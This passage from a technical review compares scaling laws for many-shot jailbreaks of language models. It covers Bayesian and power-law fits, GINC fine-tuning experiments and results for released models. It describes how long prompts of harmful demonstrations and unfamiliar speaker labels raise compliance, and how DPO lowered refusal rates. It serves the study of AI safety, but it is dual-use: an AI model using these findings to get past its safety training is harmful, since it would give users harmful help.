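K is therefore the parameter that the data determine least directly. It affects the curve only through its product with ln(P+/P−), which is the evidence per shot, so its fitted value depends on how well the data fix P−. Suppose that the upper level is 0.8 and the evidence per shot is 0.277. Then K must be 0.041 if P− is 0.001, but only half that, 0.020, if P− is one in a million. These two values of P− differ by less than 0.001, so measurement noise could easily hide the difference. A lower fitted K after safety training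 might thus mean that the model learns more slowly from its prompt, or only that the fit gave a different P−, so the evidence per shot is safer to compare.

The problem becomes worse when P− is much smaller than ρ·P+. The curve then starts near ρ·P+, because almost all the demonstrated replies come from the small weight on the demonstrated behaviour. P− has no visible effect on this starting point, so any K fits as long as the evidence per shot stays the same.

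Something similar happens at the other end if the context window runs out well before the turning point. In that range the probability is approximately

P(n) ≈ P− + ρ·(P+ − P−)·e^(n × evidence per shot)

When P− is small, the prior ρ and the in-task probability P+ affect the curve only through their product, ρ·P+, until the curve begins to level off. Before then, training that made the model less likely to give a harmful reply even when following the harmful pattern would look the same as training that lowered the prior. The early part of the curve therefore can't support the claim that safety training changes only the prior, which requires evidence that P+ did not change.

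Arora and colleagues reduce the ambiguity for yes-or-no personality tests by fitting two curves together, one from prompts that demonstrate a trait, such as psychopathy, and one from prompts that demonstrate its opposite. Both fits use the same K and the same set of priors, so any weight one behaviour loses must go to the other.

### Why the prior is not the intercept

The prior and the power law's intercept both describe where a curve starts, which makes it tempting to treat them as two names for the same thing. In terms of NLL they behave differently. Well before the turning point, and with a negligible P−, the Bayesian law gives

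NLL(n) ≈ −ln ρ − ln P+ − n × (evidence per shot)

At every n, cutting the prior by a factor of 100 adds ln 100, or 4.61, to this NLL, whereas raising the intercept of a power law with no floor multiplies the NLL. The table shows the effect of cutting the prior. It uses the full law with P+ = 0.8 and evidence of 0.277 per shot, as before, but sets P− to about 10⁻¹² and K to 0.01 so that off-task replies contribute almost nothing.

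| NLL | 0 shots | 10 shots | 20 shots | 30 shots | 40 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.01 | 4.83 | 2.20 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| ρ = 0.0001 | 9.43 | 6.66 | 3.91 | 1.46 | 0.37 |
| Difference | 4.61 | 4.47 | 3.36 | 1.21 | 0.14 |
| Ratio | 1.95 | 3.03 | 7.11 | 5.91 | 1.62 |

The difference between the two curves is nearly constant at first, then shrinks to zero as both approach the floor of −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. A change in the intercept alone would keep their ratio constant, but the ratio rises from about 2 to about 7 and then falls.

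Suppose a researcher fits a straight line through the values at 1 and 10 shots on a log-log plot. The NLL at one shot is 4.55 with the higher prior and 9.16 with the lower, so the slopes are −0.32 and −0.14. The researcher would conclude that training had more than halved the speed of in-context learning, although only the prior had changed. The reverse mistake is also possible. If training doubled the NLL at every small n, as a doubled intercept would, the Bayesian formula above could match this only by both lowering the prior and doubling the evidence per shot.

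Anil and colleagues' finding that the intercept changes is therefore a separate claim from Arora and colleagues' finding that the prior changes. The two could not both be exactly true of the same data in this early range, but noisy measurements over a short range of shots might be compatible with either.

In the first set of curves, where P− = 0.05, cutting the prior from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the starting NLL only from 2.86 to 2.99, because off-task replies make up most of the starting probability. The cut mainly delays the curve's turning point, doubling the number of shots the attack needs. A test with no shots would therefore show almost no benefit from the training.

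The two laws also differ in how much a lower starting rate of harmful replies increases the number of shots needed. Doubling the intercept of a power law with no floor quadruples that number if α is 0.5, while doubling the log of the prior odds in the Bayesian law only doubles the turning point. When α is below 1, a developer who relies on a low starting rate therefore has more reason to worry if the Bayesian law is correct.

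### An earlier result about long prompts

A year before either scaling law was published, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour to which a model gives nonzero weight. They treat the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component with weight ρ (α in their notation) and a well-behaved component with weight 1 − ρ. The weight ρ plays the same part as the prior. They score each sentence from −1 to +1 for how well-behaved it is.

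Their theorem needs two further conditions. The ill-behaved component must have an average score at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. The two components must also remain distinguishable: for text drawn from the ill-behaved component, each new sentence must favour that component over the other by more than β on average, measured as a log-likelihood ratio, however much text has gone before. Then some prompt with a length, in sentences, of

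(1/β)·[ln(1/ρ) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, where ε can be as small as one likes. In a related bound on the average score, the shift to bad behaviour follows a logistic curve centred on ln(1/ρ)/β sentences. For a small prior this is the same as n\*, with sentences in place of shots and β in place of the evidence per shot.

The mixture is the weaker assumption, since any probability distribution can be split into two parts. The result depends mainly on the condition on β. If the evidence from each further sentence shrank fast enough for the total to stay finite, no prompt, however long, could overcome a sufficiently low prior. Wolf and colleagues do extend their result to evidence that declines as a power of the prompt's length. Their theorem covers only the score of the next sentence, so a harmful answer several paragraphs long would need a separate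 analysis.

They also tried to estimate the quantities for Llama 2 13B Chat. The true components aren't accessible, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to show an undesired trait and used it as a stand-in for the ill-behaved component. They estimated ln(1/ρ)/β from how quickly the original model's predictions approached the copy's. The result was about 3 sentences, close to the length at which the model's behaviour actually changed.

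When Wolf and colleagues repeated this with the version of the model that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, the estimated β was about five times smaller. They conjecture that such training lowers the prior of bad behaviour but makes each piece of evidence for it count more. The second effect can outweigh the first. If training cut the prior from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁸, the evidence needed to overcome it would grow fourfold, from 4.6 to 18.4, but with a fivefold increase in β, a shorter prompt than before would be enough to produce the behaviour. If this conjecture is right, the claim that training changes only the prior is false, and the change in β is bad for safety. Wolf and colleagues leave the question open, and the support for the conjecture is thin, since it comes from two traits in one family of models and relies on fine-tuned stand-ins.

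### Whether models follow Bayes' rule

Falck, Wang and Holmes tested for the martingale property, which every Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a biased coin and gives heads a 60% chance on the next flip. If the model then makes up 20 more flips itself and forecasts again, the new forecast will vary from run to run, but over many runs it should still average 60%, because the invented flips contain no new information about the coin.

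With 50 observed coin flips and 25 generated by the model, most of the models that Falck and colleagues tested stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 as the main exception. With 100 generated flips, departures from this range were more frequent. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a simple text task, which was to continue a list of patients stating whether each had a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

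It is less clear how far this damages the scaling law. Long sequences generated by the model are a harsh test because the chance of going astray grows with each step. Falck and colleagues give a formula for this. For example, a model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step will do so in 22% of 25-step sequences and 63% of 100-step sequences. This kind of drift doesn't arise in a many-shot jailbreak, where the attacker supplies the shots. However, failing the test implies that a model's predictions depend on the order of the data, which the derivation of the law rules out.

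Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, answer that sensitivity to order is a matter of degree. They measure a model's departure from Bayesian prediction by how much it raises average log loss, and argue that a model can be close to Bayesian on this measure even if reordering the examples changes its answers. A scaling law describes averages over many prompts, so it may only require models to be Bayesian in this weaker sense.

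The most favourable evidence comes from Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They gave small open models sequences of coin flips and compared the models' forecasts with exact Bayesian ones. All the models started with a bias towards heads. Models without instruction tuning (fine-tuning to follow users' requests) gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Including actual flips in the prompt shifted the forecasts much more effectively than stating the bias, and Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors rather than faulty updating.

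However, their data fit Bayes' rule only with a modification. In one experiment, the coin came up heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. The models' forecasts matched those of a learner that multiplies its accumulated counts, including those from its prior, by a factor below 1 before adding each new flip. The best-fitting factor was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. With these factors, all past flips together count for about 8 and 2 flips, respectively. Some forgetting is reasonable when the coin changes halfway, so the models may not forget as fast with a steady coin. The factor was also lower after instruction tuning in Gemma 2 2B, but higher in Mistral 7B. This suggests that fine-tuning can change how a model updates as well as its prior, though coin flips are very different from harmful requests.

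Forgetting would change the law's forecasts considerably. If the log odds shrank by 10% before each shot added its 0.277, a prior of 0.01 would reach even odds after about 9 shots instead of 17, and a prior of 0.0001 after about 14 instead of 33. Fewer shots would be needed because the shrinkage also weakens the prior. If only the evidence from earlier shots shrank, the total evidence could never exceed 2.77, which is too little to bring either prior to even odds.

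More recent tests also find that models update in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In *BayesBench* (2026), models predicted coin flips over 100 turns. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to even odds, while larger models' predictions frequently became too confident. In Arora and colleagues' law, these errors would correspond roughly to a K that is too low and too high, respectively. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how models combine a piece of outside evidence with their prior probabilities for the answer to an arithmetic problem. Bayes' rule gives the prior log odds a weight of 1, but the nine models gave them weights between 0.20 and 0.65. If models also underweighted the prior in jailbreaks, a forecast based on the model's behaviour at zero shots would overestimate the number of shots needed. At a weight of 0.5, the 17 shots in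 the example would become about 8.

The formula is consistent with most of these findings, because it requires only that the log odds of the demonstrated behaviour rise steadily with the number of shots. A learner that consistently underweights evidence meets this requirement, and a mechanism that doesn't involve inference could too. Arora and colleagues consider their results compatible with a Bayesian interpretation, but don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners, since formulas with no Bayesian basis fit equally well. Similarly, a fall in the fitted ρ describes how a curve has moved. It is evidence that the model still "knows" the harmful behaviour only to the extent that the model actually weighs one known task against another.

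## Experiments on small models trained on synthetic data

Arora and colleagues also tested the laws on small models that they trained on synthetic text, because nobody can check a prior fitted to a released language model without knowing how much of its training text showed each kind of behaviour. The synthetic text came in equal shares from five sources, so each source has a true prior of one fifth. The researchers could then fine-tune a model towards one source and measure the effect on the other four.

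### The GINC dataset

The synthetic text comes from GINC, a dataset that Xie and colleagues built to accompany their theory of in-context learning. Each source is a hidden Markov model. Its states emit the tokens but do not appear in the text, so predicting the next token requires inferring the state that emits it.

In GINC, a hidden state pairs an entity with a property, much as a biography pairs a person with a nationality. There are 10 entities and 10 properties, and a fixed table gives the token for each of the 100 pairs. The entity has at least a 90% chance of staying the same from one token to the next, while the property changes quickly. The five sources share the table and the entity probabilities and differ only in which property tends to follow which, so a name might lead to a nationality in one source and to an occupation in another. A program writes each document by picking a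 source at random and generating 10,240 tokens from it.

Arora and colleagues trained models with 1 to 16 layers and 8 million to 114 million parameters, using the architecture of GPT-2, a 2019 transformer from OpenAI. Each training step takes more compute in a deep model than in a shallow one, so they gave the shallow models more passes over the data to make total compute about the same for all the models. Models with one or two layers did not learn from examples in the prompt, so they fitted the scaling laws only to the models with 3, 4, 8, 12 and 16 layers.

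The test prompts contain examples from a single source, each 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens long, with a special token between them. Each measurement is the probability that the model gives to the correct last token of an example. Because the answer is one token, the curve can't mix the model's growing tendency to follow the source with improvement at imitating long replies, as curves for real jailbreaks can.

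In earlier experiments on GINC, Xie and colleagues found that extra examples in the prompt didn't help a four-layer model trained on a single source. Extra examples also didn't help when the prompts came from five sources absent from the training text. In-context learning on GINC therefore amounts to recognising one of a few known sources, which is what the Bayesian law assumes.

Even so, the models did not behave like ideal Bayesian learners. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%. In a variant with 12 sources and more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, and recovered only with more examples. None of the laws discussed here can reproduce this dip, because each describes a curve that only rises.

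### Fits to the whole curve

For each model and example length, Arora and colleagues fitted the curves of all five sources together. The Bayesian law has 31 constants in its full form, including K, and 16 in the two-task form. They also tried a third form with 16 constants, in which each source gives the same probability to examples from every other source.

| Law | Constants | NRMSE, whole curve | NRMSE, predicting from the first 5% |
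|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 15 | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Bounded power law | 20 | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |
| Log-logistic | 20 | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
| Bayesian, two-task form | 16 | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |
| Bayesian, third form | 16 | 0.0279 | 0.0603 |
| Bayesian, full form | 31 | 0.0269 | 0.1820 |

The laws fit the whole curve almost equally well. Their error depends far more on example length than on the formula. The power law's average error is 0.045 with three-token examples and 0.020 with ten-token ones, compared with 0.046 and 0.020 for the two-task Bayesian law. Much of the remaining error probably comes from variation between prompts, which no smooth curve could follow. Even when the data come from a known mixture of sources and the models pick among those sources, a good fit gives no reason to prefer the Bayesian formula.

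### Predicting the rest of the curve

The laws differ more when used for prediction. When fitted to the first 5% of the points, the two-task Bayesian law had the lowest error at all five depths. The next table shows the average error across the five depths as the laws are fitted to more of the curve. The averages are calculated from Arora and colleagues' results for each depth.

| Share of the curve seen | Bayesian | Power law | Bounded power law | Log-logistic |
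|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0493 | 0.0622 | 0.1138 | 0.0814 |
| 10% | 0.0439 | 0.0415 | 0.0572 | 0.0611 |
| 20% | 0.0347 | 0.0342 | 0.0356 | 0.0354 |
| 50% | 0.0295 | 0.0288 | 0.0287 | 0.0286 |

At 10%, the power law already has a slightly lower average error than the Bayesian law. Its error is lower in the models with 8, 12 and 16 layers, while the Bayesian law's is lower in those with 3 and 4. At 50%, the Bayesian law has the highest average error of the four, though by very little.

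The reversal does not appear in every set of models. Among models trained for equal numbers of steps instead of equal compute, the Bayesian law also had a lower error than the power law from the first 10% (0.0467 versus 0.0664).

The Bayesian law's lead at 5% may owe more to its small number of constants than to Bayes' theorem. The models' context window holds 1,024 tokens, or about 93 ten-token examples, so if the prompts fill it, the first 5% of the curve covers only four or five shots. A formula with four constants per source, like the bounded power law or the log-logistic curve, can match so few points closely and still predict the rest of the curve badly. The full form of the Bayesian law supports this explanation, because it stays closest to the theorem but has the most constants and the highest error, 0.1820. Arora and colleagues added an assumption to reduce the number of constants,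 and the resulting form has the lowest error.

For jailbreaks, the relevant extrapolation is from Anil and colleagues' 205 shots to a full million-token window, a factor of about 14. This falls between predicting a whole curve from its first 10%, a tenfold extrapolation, and predicting it from its first 5%, a twentyfold one. The Bayesian law's lead disappears in that range.

### Recovered priors and efficiency

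The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as expected for five sources with equal shares, and they came closer to equality with longer examples. This is encouraging, but it was an easy test because the five sources are built alike. Their curves should look alike, and a formula that treats them alike will tend to give each a prior of about a fifth. A mixture in which one source supplied 90% of the text and another 1% would have tested much better whether the law can recover a prior.

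Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, measured a model's prior more directly. They trained a transformer on sequences of coin flips, drawing each coin's bias uniformly at random, then had it generate many long sequences from an empty prompt. They treated the share of heads in each sequence as one draw from the model's prior over biases, and these draws closely followed the training distribution. When the prompt instead contained 32 flips with 5 heads, the draws came close to the exact Bayesian posterior.

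Aswadi and colleagues developed this method because different priors and posteriors can produce the same predictions. The prior in a scaling law is inferred entirely from predictions, so a close fit doesn't establish that the model has that prior. In GINC the ground truth is known, which partly makes up for this weakness.

The efficiency K rose with example length. Arora and colleagues describe this as faster learning from more informative examples, but a perfect Bayesian learner would show the same rise, because every token in an example is evidence about the source, while P+ and P− refer only to the last one. If each token carried the same amount of evidence, a perfect learner would have a K of about 3 with three-token examples and about 10 with ten-token ones. K = 1 is therefore the wrong standard for these prompts, and K can differ between two sets of prompts even if the model learns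 equally well from both.

K also tended to rise with depth. Example length can't explain this, since the deep and shallow models were given the same kinds of prompts. Deeper models may use the evidence better, but the fitted K also depends on the fitted P−, which the curves determine poorly.

### Supervised fine-tuning on one source

To imitate safety training, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned the models on text from only one source. This source represents the behaviour a developer wants, and the other four represent behaviours to suppress. They prompted the fine-tuned models with examples from each source and fitted the laws again. If training changed only the prior, the suppressed sources' curves would start lower but reach the same level after enough examples.

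The claim that training moves only the prior roughly held for light fine-tuning on GINC. The fitted prior shifted abruptly to the favoured source once the number of fine-tuning examples passed a threshold, while the in-task probabilities changed little. The claim failed for heavy fine-tuning, which also lowered the in-task probabilities of the suppressed sources. Even after many examples from one of these sources, the model gave the correct token a lower probability than before.

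Some of the abruptness may come from plotting probabilities instead of log odds. If every fine-tuning example raised the log odds of the favoured source by the same amount, its prior would still climb steeply from 0.2 and then flatten near 1. After that, the weight left on the other sources could keep shrinking by factors of ten without visibly changing the favoured source's prior. This remaining weight matters most for an attack because the turning point depends on its logarithm.

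A lower in-task probability protects a model by reducing both the final probability of the demonstrated reply and the evidence from each shot, neither of which a lower prior changes. In the earlier made-up case, with P+ = 0.8, P− = 0.05, K = 0.1 and a prior of 0.01, the turning point came at about 17 shots and the probability of the demonstrated reply levelled off at 80%. If training lowers P+ to 0.2 and changes nothing else, that probability levels off at 20%. The evidence per shot also halves, from 0.277 to 0.139, which moves the turning point to about 33 shots.

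The fitted fall in P+ is well supported only where a suppressed source's curve levels off within the context window. Where the curve stays low throughout, a lower prior would produce the same pattern, and the curve might have risen with a longer prompt.

A lower P+ also does not mean that the model has lost what it learned. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) also used artificial tasks with known rules, but they examined the models' internals and fine-tuned them further. They found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them. A few more training steps on a related task revived a capability that seemed lost. A behaviour could therefore become unreachable through examples in the prompt but remain easy to restore by changing the weights. This affects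 who can carry out an attack, since anyone can write a prompt but further training requires access to the weights or a fine-tuning service.

Arora and colleagues also examined how these effects vary with model size. In models trained for equal numbers of steps, larger models needed more fine-tuning before the prior shifted, and still more before the in-task probabilities fell. This suggested that fine-tuning becomes more superficial with scale, but much of the apparent effect of size on the in-task probabilities disappeared in models matched by compute. Training for equal steps had left the small models badly undertrained. The three-layer model's loss on new text was 1.382, compared with 1.341 after training with matched compute, while the 16-layer model's loss barely differed. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect fine-tuning to work less well on larger models simply because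 they are larger.

### Direct preference optimisation

The DPO experiment used pairs of texts, one from the favoured source and the other from one of the remaining four. A very small amount of this training suppressed the four sources so strongly that examples in the prompt could not bring them back. With more training, the probability of text from the favoured source also fell, and the learning curve eventually collapsed.

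The DPO objective rewards only the preferred text's probability relative to the rejected text's, so training can weaken the behaviour it is meant to promote. Suppose both texts start with a probability of 0.10, and training lowers the preferred text to 0.05 and the rejected text to 0.001. The preferred text is now half as likely, but the ratio has risen from 1 to 50, so this counts as a large improvement under the objective. The probability lost by both texts must go elsewhere, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirms experimentally that it goes to responses outside the training data.

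All the laws fitted worse as either kind of fine-tuning continued. The table shows the NRMSE for the Bayesian law and the power law, again averaged over the five depths.

| Fine-tuning examples | SFT, Bayesian | SFT, power law | DPO, Bayesian | DPO, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.054 | 0.053 |
| 250 | 0.042 | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| 500 | 0.055 | 0.054 | 0.060 | 0.058 |
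| 1,000 | 0.076 | 0.075 | 0.118 | 0.116 |
| 2,500 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| 5,000 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.119 | 0.117 |

The jump in the DPO columns at 1,000 examples comes mostly from the 12-layer model, whose error reached 0.271. Otherwise, the errors after heavy training are similar for the two methods and nearly identical for the two laws. Part of the increase comes from how NRMSE is calculated, since the same absolute error produces a higher NRMSE once training has lowered the probabilities.

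This problem became extreme in models trained for equal numbers of steps. The average NRMSE was about 0.028 before fine-tuning and about 0.08 after supervised fine-tuning, but after DPO it was between 27,000 and 33,000 for the three non-Bayesian laws and 197,000 for the Bayesian law. Since an error in a probability can't exceed 1, the Bayesian law's average could only be this high if the observed probabilities in at least one run averaged no more than about five in a million. The favoured source had collapsed completely in the smaller models, leaving hardly any curve to fit, so these figures are of little use in judging which formula is better.

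DPO on GINC nonetheless shows that training can prevent in-context learning from eliciting a behaviour, and it did so with few examples. It is harder to say whether DPO can do this without eventually ruining the favoured behaviour. The experiment suggests that a developer would have to stop the training early.

### How far the results carry over to language models

Unlike most comparisons between released models, experiments on GINC can establish causes. The researcher compares the same model before and after fine-tuning and chooses every text it sees in between, so any change in its curve must come from the fine-tuning. Because the sources are known, the researcher can also calculate what a perfect Bayesian learner would predict for any prompt. Xie and colleagues used such a calculation to define the correct answers. Comparing the results of this calculation with the fitted P+, P− and evidence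 per shot would test the law more strictly than the check on the priors does.

It is much less certain that language models trained on natural text behave the same way, and Arora and colleagues say they cannot guarantee it. The suppressed sources supplied 80% of GINC's pretraining text, whereas assistants that comply with harmful requests presumably supply a tiny part of a real model's. The amount of fine-tuning is also hard to relate to practice. In the runs matched by steps, the largest supervised sets had as many examples as all of pretraining. Safety training normally uses far less data than pretraining, so the light fine-tuning, which mainly changed the prior, may be the better guide to real models.

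Training on a small number of sources also favours the Bayesian law. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) reports that transformers trained on few regression tasks behaved like a Bayesian learner whose prior covers exactly those tasks. Transformers trained on enough different tasks stopped behaving this way and could solve tasks they had never seen. A broader Bayesian account may still cover this. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes models as averaging between a predictor based only on the training tasks and one based on the wider family they come from, and this account predicted the models' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. But a law with a fixed list of tasks, like the one fitted to GINC, cannot represent behaviour that a model first learns from the prompt.

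DPO can cause similar damage in models trained on natural language. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), DPO training on unsafe requests was meant to make two models safer, but it lowered their refusal rates on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For over 70% of the prompts, both the preferred and the rejected reply were refusals. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another made both less likely, and some of that probability shifted to harmful answers.

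## Curve fits to released language models

Released models, unlike those trained on GINC, have no known prior that researchers can check a fit against. Researchers can only compare how well different formulas fit a model's behaviour, or change something and see how the curve changes.

### Five models from 2023

Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B yes-or-no questions that test for psychopathy. About 128 shots were enough to make the models give the psychopathic answer almost every time. Once the prompt held enough shots, each model's NLL fell along a straight line on a log-log plot, as it would under a power law with no floor. The line fits the first few shots less well than the later part of each curve, and the bounded formula fits those first shots better.

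The curves look smoother than independent measurements would. The team shuffled the question-answer pairs into one list and cut overlapping stretches from it. Each stretch gave one NLL for every number of shots up to its length, so the average at 21 shots covers almost the same answers as the average at 20. This helps when comparing slopes, because an unusually hard answer affects neighbouring points about equally. But it also means that thirty points on a line are much weaker evidence for the formula than thirty independent measurements would be.

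Anil and colleagues give no error bars, arguing that a fixed computing budget is better used to show the same trend on many datasets than to measure it very precisely on one. Their case for the power law therefore depends on how widely the trend recurs and on whether its constants remain sensible when the task, prompt or model changes.

### Harm categories, ordinary tasks and prompt formats

On Claude 2.0, the four categories of forbidden request gave power laws with similar exponents, although deceiving people and buying illegal goods have little in common. This could mean that a single process drives the attack in every category, or it may mostly show that Claude 2.0 picked up the style of the prepared answers at a similar rate each time. A single model without safety training wrote those answers for all four categories, and the NLL of a long reply depends far more on its wording than on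 the model's willingness to comply. The judged replies differed more between categories, and at 64 shots the success rate for deception was more than twice that for violent or hateful requests.

Anil and colleagues also tried six harmless benchmarks covering logic, trivia and common sense: LogiQA, TruthfulQA, Winogrande, TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA and CREAK. The NLL of the correct answers again followed power laws, which they take as some evidence that the jailbreak relies on the same mechanisms as in-context learning in general.

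The evidence is weak, because different learning processes can produce curves of the same shape. Also, the curves for harmless tasks come from the pretrained model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0, while the jailbreak curves come from Claude 2.0 itself, after safety training. A difference in exponent between a harmless task and a harmful one could therefore be due to either the task or the training.

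A third comparison kept the model and task fixed and changed the prompt format. Anil and colleagues altered the speaker labels in three different ways, using the dataset in which the misbehaviour is insulting the user. This changed the intercept substantially but barely changed the slope. The new formats seemed to make the attack more effective, and the team tentatively suggests this is because safety training covered only the usual labels.

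To check whether a model was learning the format, they also replaced the usual labels with unrelated words and tracked the model's internal vectors for those words. Over the first few shots, the vectors became more like those of the speakers the words stood for, even in conversations where the roles started out reversed. The model apparently learns from the prompt which label belongs to the assistant, which may be why an unfamiliar format doesn't stop the attack for long.

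Parallel lines on this plot don't prove that format affects only the power law's intercept. A lower intercept multiplies every NLL by the same factor, whereas a higher prior in the Bayesian law roughly subtracts a constant before the turning point. These two changes are almost impossible to tell apart for long replies with high NLLs, such as the insults, whose NLLs are around 120 to 140. For example, suppose that the NLL falls from 140 to 130 between 2 and 32 shots with the usual labels, and that a new format subtracts 10 from every value, so that it falls from 130 to 120. The two slopes are −0.027 and −0.029, which look identical on a plot.

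### Model size

Anil and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning. The larger models needed fewer shots to reach a given probability of a harmful answer, and their exponents were larger. If this trend continued, the attack would become more effective as developers built bigger models.

In an appendix, however, they fitted a "double scaling law" in which the exponent doesn't depend on size at all. They used four models from an older family, with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). With S for the number of parameters, the law is

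NLL(n, S) = A·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + B·(1 + S/S_c)^(−δ)

The first term is the bounded power law in the number of shots. The second replaces the floor and shrinks as the model grows. All the models share the constants A, B, n_c, S_c, α and δ, so a larger model has a lower curve but the same α. This law accurately fitted the results on TruthfulQA and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not those on the psychopathy questions.

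The floor may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose two models share the term 10·n^(−0.5), but the small one has a floor of 4 and the large one a floor of 0.5. From 4 to 64 shots, the small model's NLL falls from 9 to 5.25 and the large model's from 5.5 to 1.75. On a log-log plot, a straight line through these values has a slope of −0.19 for the small model and −0.41 for the large one. A fit that omits the floor would therefore make the large model appear to learn about twice as fast, even though the two models differ only in their floors.

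This explanation may not cover the Claude 2.0 family. The NLLs in that comparison are around 0.1 to 1, as expected for short answers such as "yes" and "no". The double law failed on the one yes-or-no test of harmful behaviour that Anil and colleagues mention, so the exponent may really depend on model size in this family.

Forecasts depend on whether model size affects the floor or the exponent. If size affects only the floor, a larger model's NLL is lower than a smaller model's by the same amount at every number of shots. If it affects the exponent, the ratio between the two models' NLLs keeps growing as the prompt gets longer.

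### Four laws on seven models

Arora and colleagues compared the formulas on seven instruction-tuned models from Google's Gemma family and Meta's Llama 3 family, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, they built 50 prompts and filled the context window with shots. They discarded the last 10% of each window because many of the models deteriorated there.

The log-logistic curve had the lowest average NRMSE at 0.1599, followed by the Bayesian law at 0.1628, the bounded power law at 0.1637 and the plain power law at 0.1675. Most of these differences weren't statistically significant, but the log-logistic curve's advantage over the Bayesian law was.

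These averages combine very different datasets, so the next table gives the average over the seven models for each kind of prompt, calculated from the errors that Arora and colleagues list. The persona sets are yes-or-no questions about psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. The jailbreak set pairs HarmBench requests with compliant answers from a model without safety training.

| Dataset | Bayesian | Bounded power law | Log-logistic | Power law |
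|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak set | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Three persona sets | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| LogiQA | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| CREAK | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Outside the jailbreak set, the choice of formula does not change the error to two decimal places. On the jailbreak set, the NRMSE of individual fits ranges from 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.23 for Gemma 2B, compared with 0.008 to 0.11 on the persona sets. At 1.23, the typical error was larger than the average probability.

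The jailbreak set contributes almost two thirds of the Bayesian law's total error, so the ranking depends largely on that set. Gemma 7B matters more than any other model. Its error on the jailbreak set was 0.42 for the Bayesian law and the log-logistic curve, 0.58 for the bounded power law and 0.63 for the plain power law. If only Gemma 7B's jailbreak results are left out, the overall average errors are about 0.153 for the log-logistic curve and the bounded power law, and 0.156 for the Bayesian law and the plain power law. The Bayesian law then no longer beats either power law.

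Some of the high errors on the jailbreak set may reflect low probabilities, which inflate the NRMSE. But the four formulas also tend to have high errors in the same cases. In at least 10 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset, the three non-Bayesian formulas have the same error to four decimal places, including 0.8161 for Gemma 1.1 2B on the jailbreak set. This would happen if each formula's best fit was the same nearly flat line. Data like these give no reason to prefer one shape of learning curve over another.

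For the jailbreak set, Arora and colleagues avoided the cost of a judge by recording only the probability of the three words that begin every prepared answer, which signal that the assistant is about to comply. Because the phrase is short and fixed, the result doesn't depend on the wording of a long reply, unlike Anil and colleagues' NLLs. However, a model can learn to repeat an opening it has seen in every shot without becoming much more willing to give harmful help. It could also comply in other words, which this measure would miss, or begin with the phrase and then refuse. The persona questions are less open to this problem because the answer that matches the trait is sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no", so repeating one word isn't enough.

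The prompts in this comparison were short as well. Arora and colleagues ran the models with context windows of 4,000 to 8,192 tokens. If their jailbreak shots were about as long as the 340-token shots of Anil and colleagues, the part of the window they used held only about 10 to 22 shots. Claude 2.0 gave harmful replies less than 6% of the time with 16 shots, so much of the rise in a many-shot jailbreak may lie beyond the measured range. Arora and colleagues report how well each law fits the whole measured curve for these models, but their evidence that the Bayesian law predicts better from a few shots comes from GINC.

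### A law with diminishing evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, which they first published in November 2025 and revised in March 2026. They start from the Bayesian sum of prior and evidence but let later shots count for less than earlier ones:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = b + g·n^(1−β)

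Here p is the probability of the answer that matches the demonstrated behaviour, b is the log of the prior odds, and g sets the strength of the evidence. The constant β (α in the paper's notation) determines how quickly additional shots lose weight. When β = 0, every shot counts equally, and the law becomes the two-task Bayesian law with P+ = 1 and P− = 0.

To derive it, they first imagine an ideal learner that counts mismatches. Every shot agrees with the demonstrated behaviour and contradicts the alternative, so the evidence grows in proportion to n. They then bring in the power law. If the NLL of the i-th answer exceeds its floor by A·i^(−β), the total excess over n shots is

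A·(1^(−β) + 2^(−β) + … + n^(−β)) ≈ [A / (1 − β)]·n^(1−β)

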